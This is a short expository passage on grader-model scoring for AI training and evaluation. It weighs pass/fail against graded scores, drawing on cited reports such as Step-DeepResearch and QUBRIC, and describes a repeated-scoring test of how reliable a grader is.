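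Graders are also least reliable in the middle of a scale. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a research agent whose developers first had a grader model mark each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Strong models agreed less with each other, and with human experts, about the middle category, so the developers reduced the three verdicts to two. This loses information. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) points out that an answer can move from 0 to 0.5 without changing a pass/fail verdict. Training then can't reward the improvement, and a developer who monitors only the verdicts won't see it.

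Pass/fail scores are better supported for tasks with a definite answer that the model sometimes gets right, and for judgements where experts disagree about intermediate scores. Graded scores are better supported when the model almost never succeeds completely and the grader can measure partial success reliably. A developer can test that reliability by having the grader score the same answers several times. If the scores for one answer vary as much as the scores for different answers, the scale has too many levels.

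For rubrics, the grader model can give each criterion a separate 0 or 1, as in *QUBRIC* (2026), and these can be combined into the weighted score described earlier. An expert can check each verdict, and ties are less common because the total can take many values.
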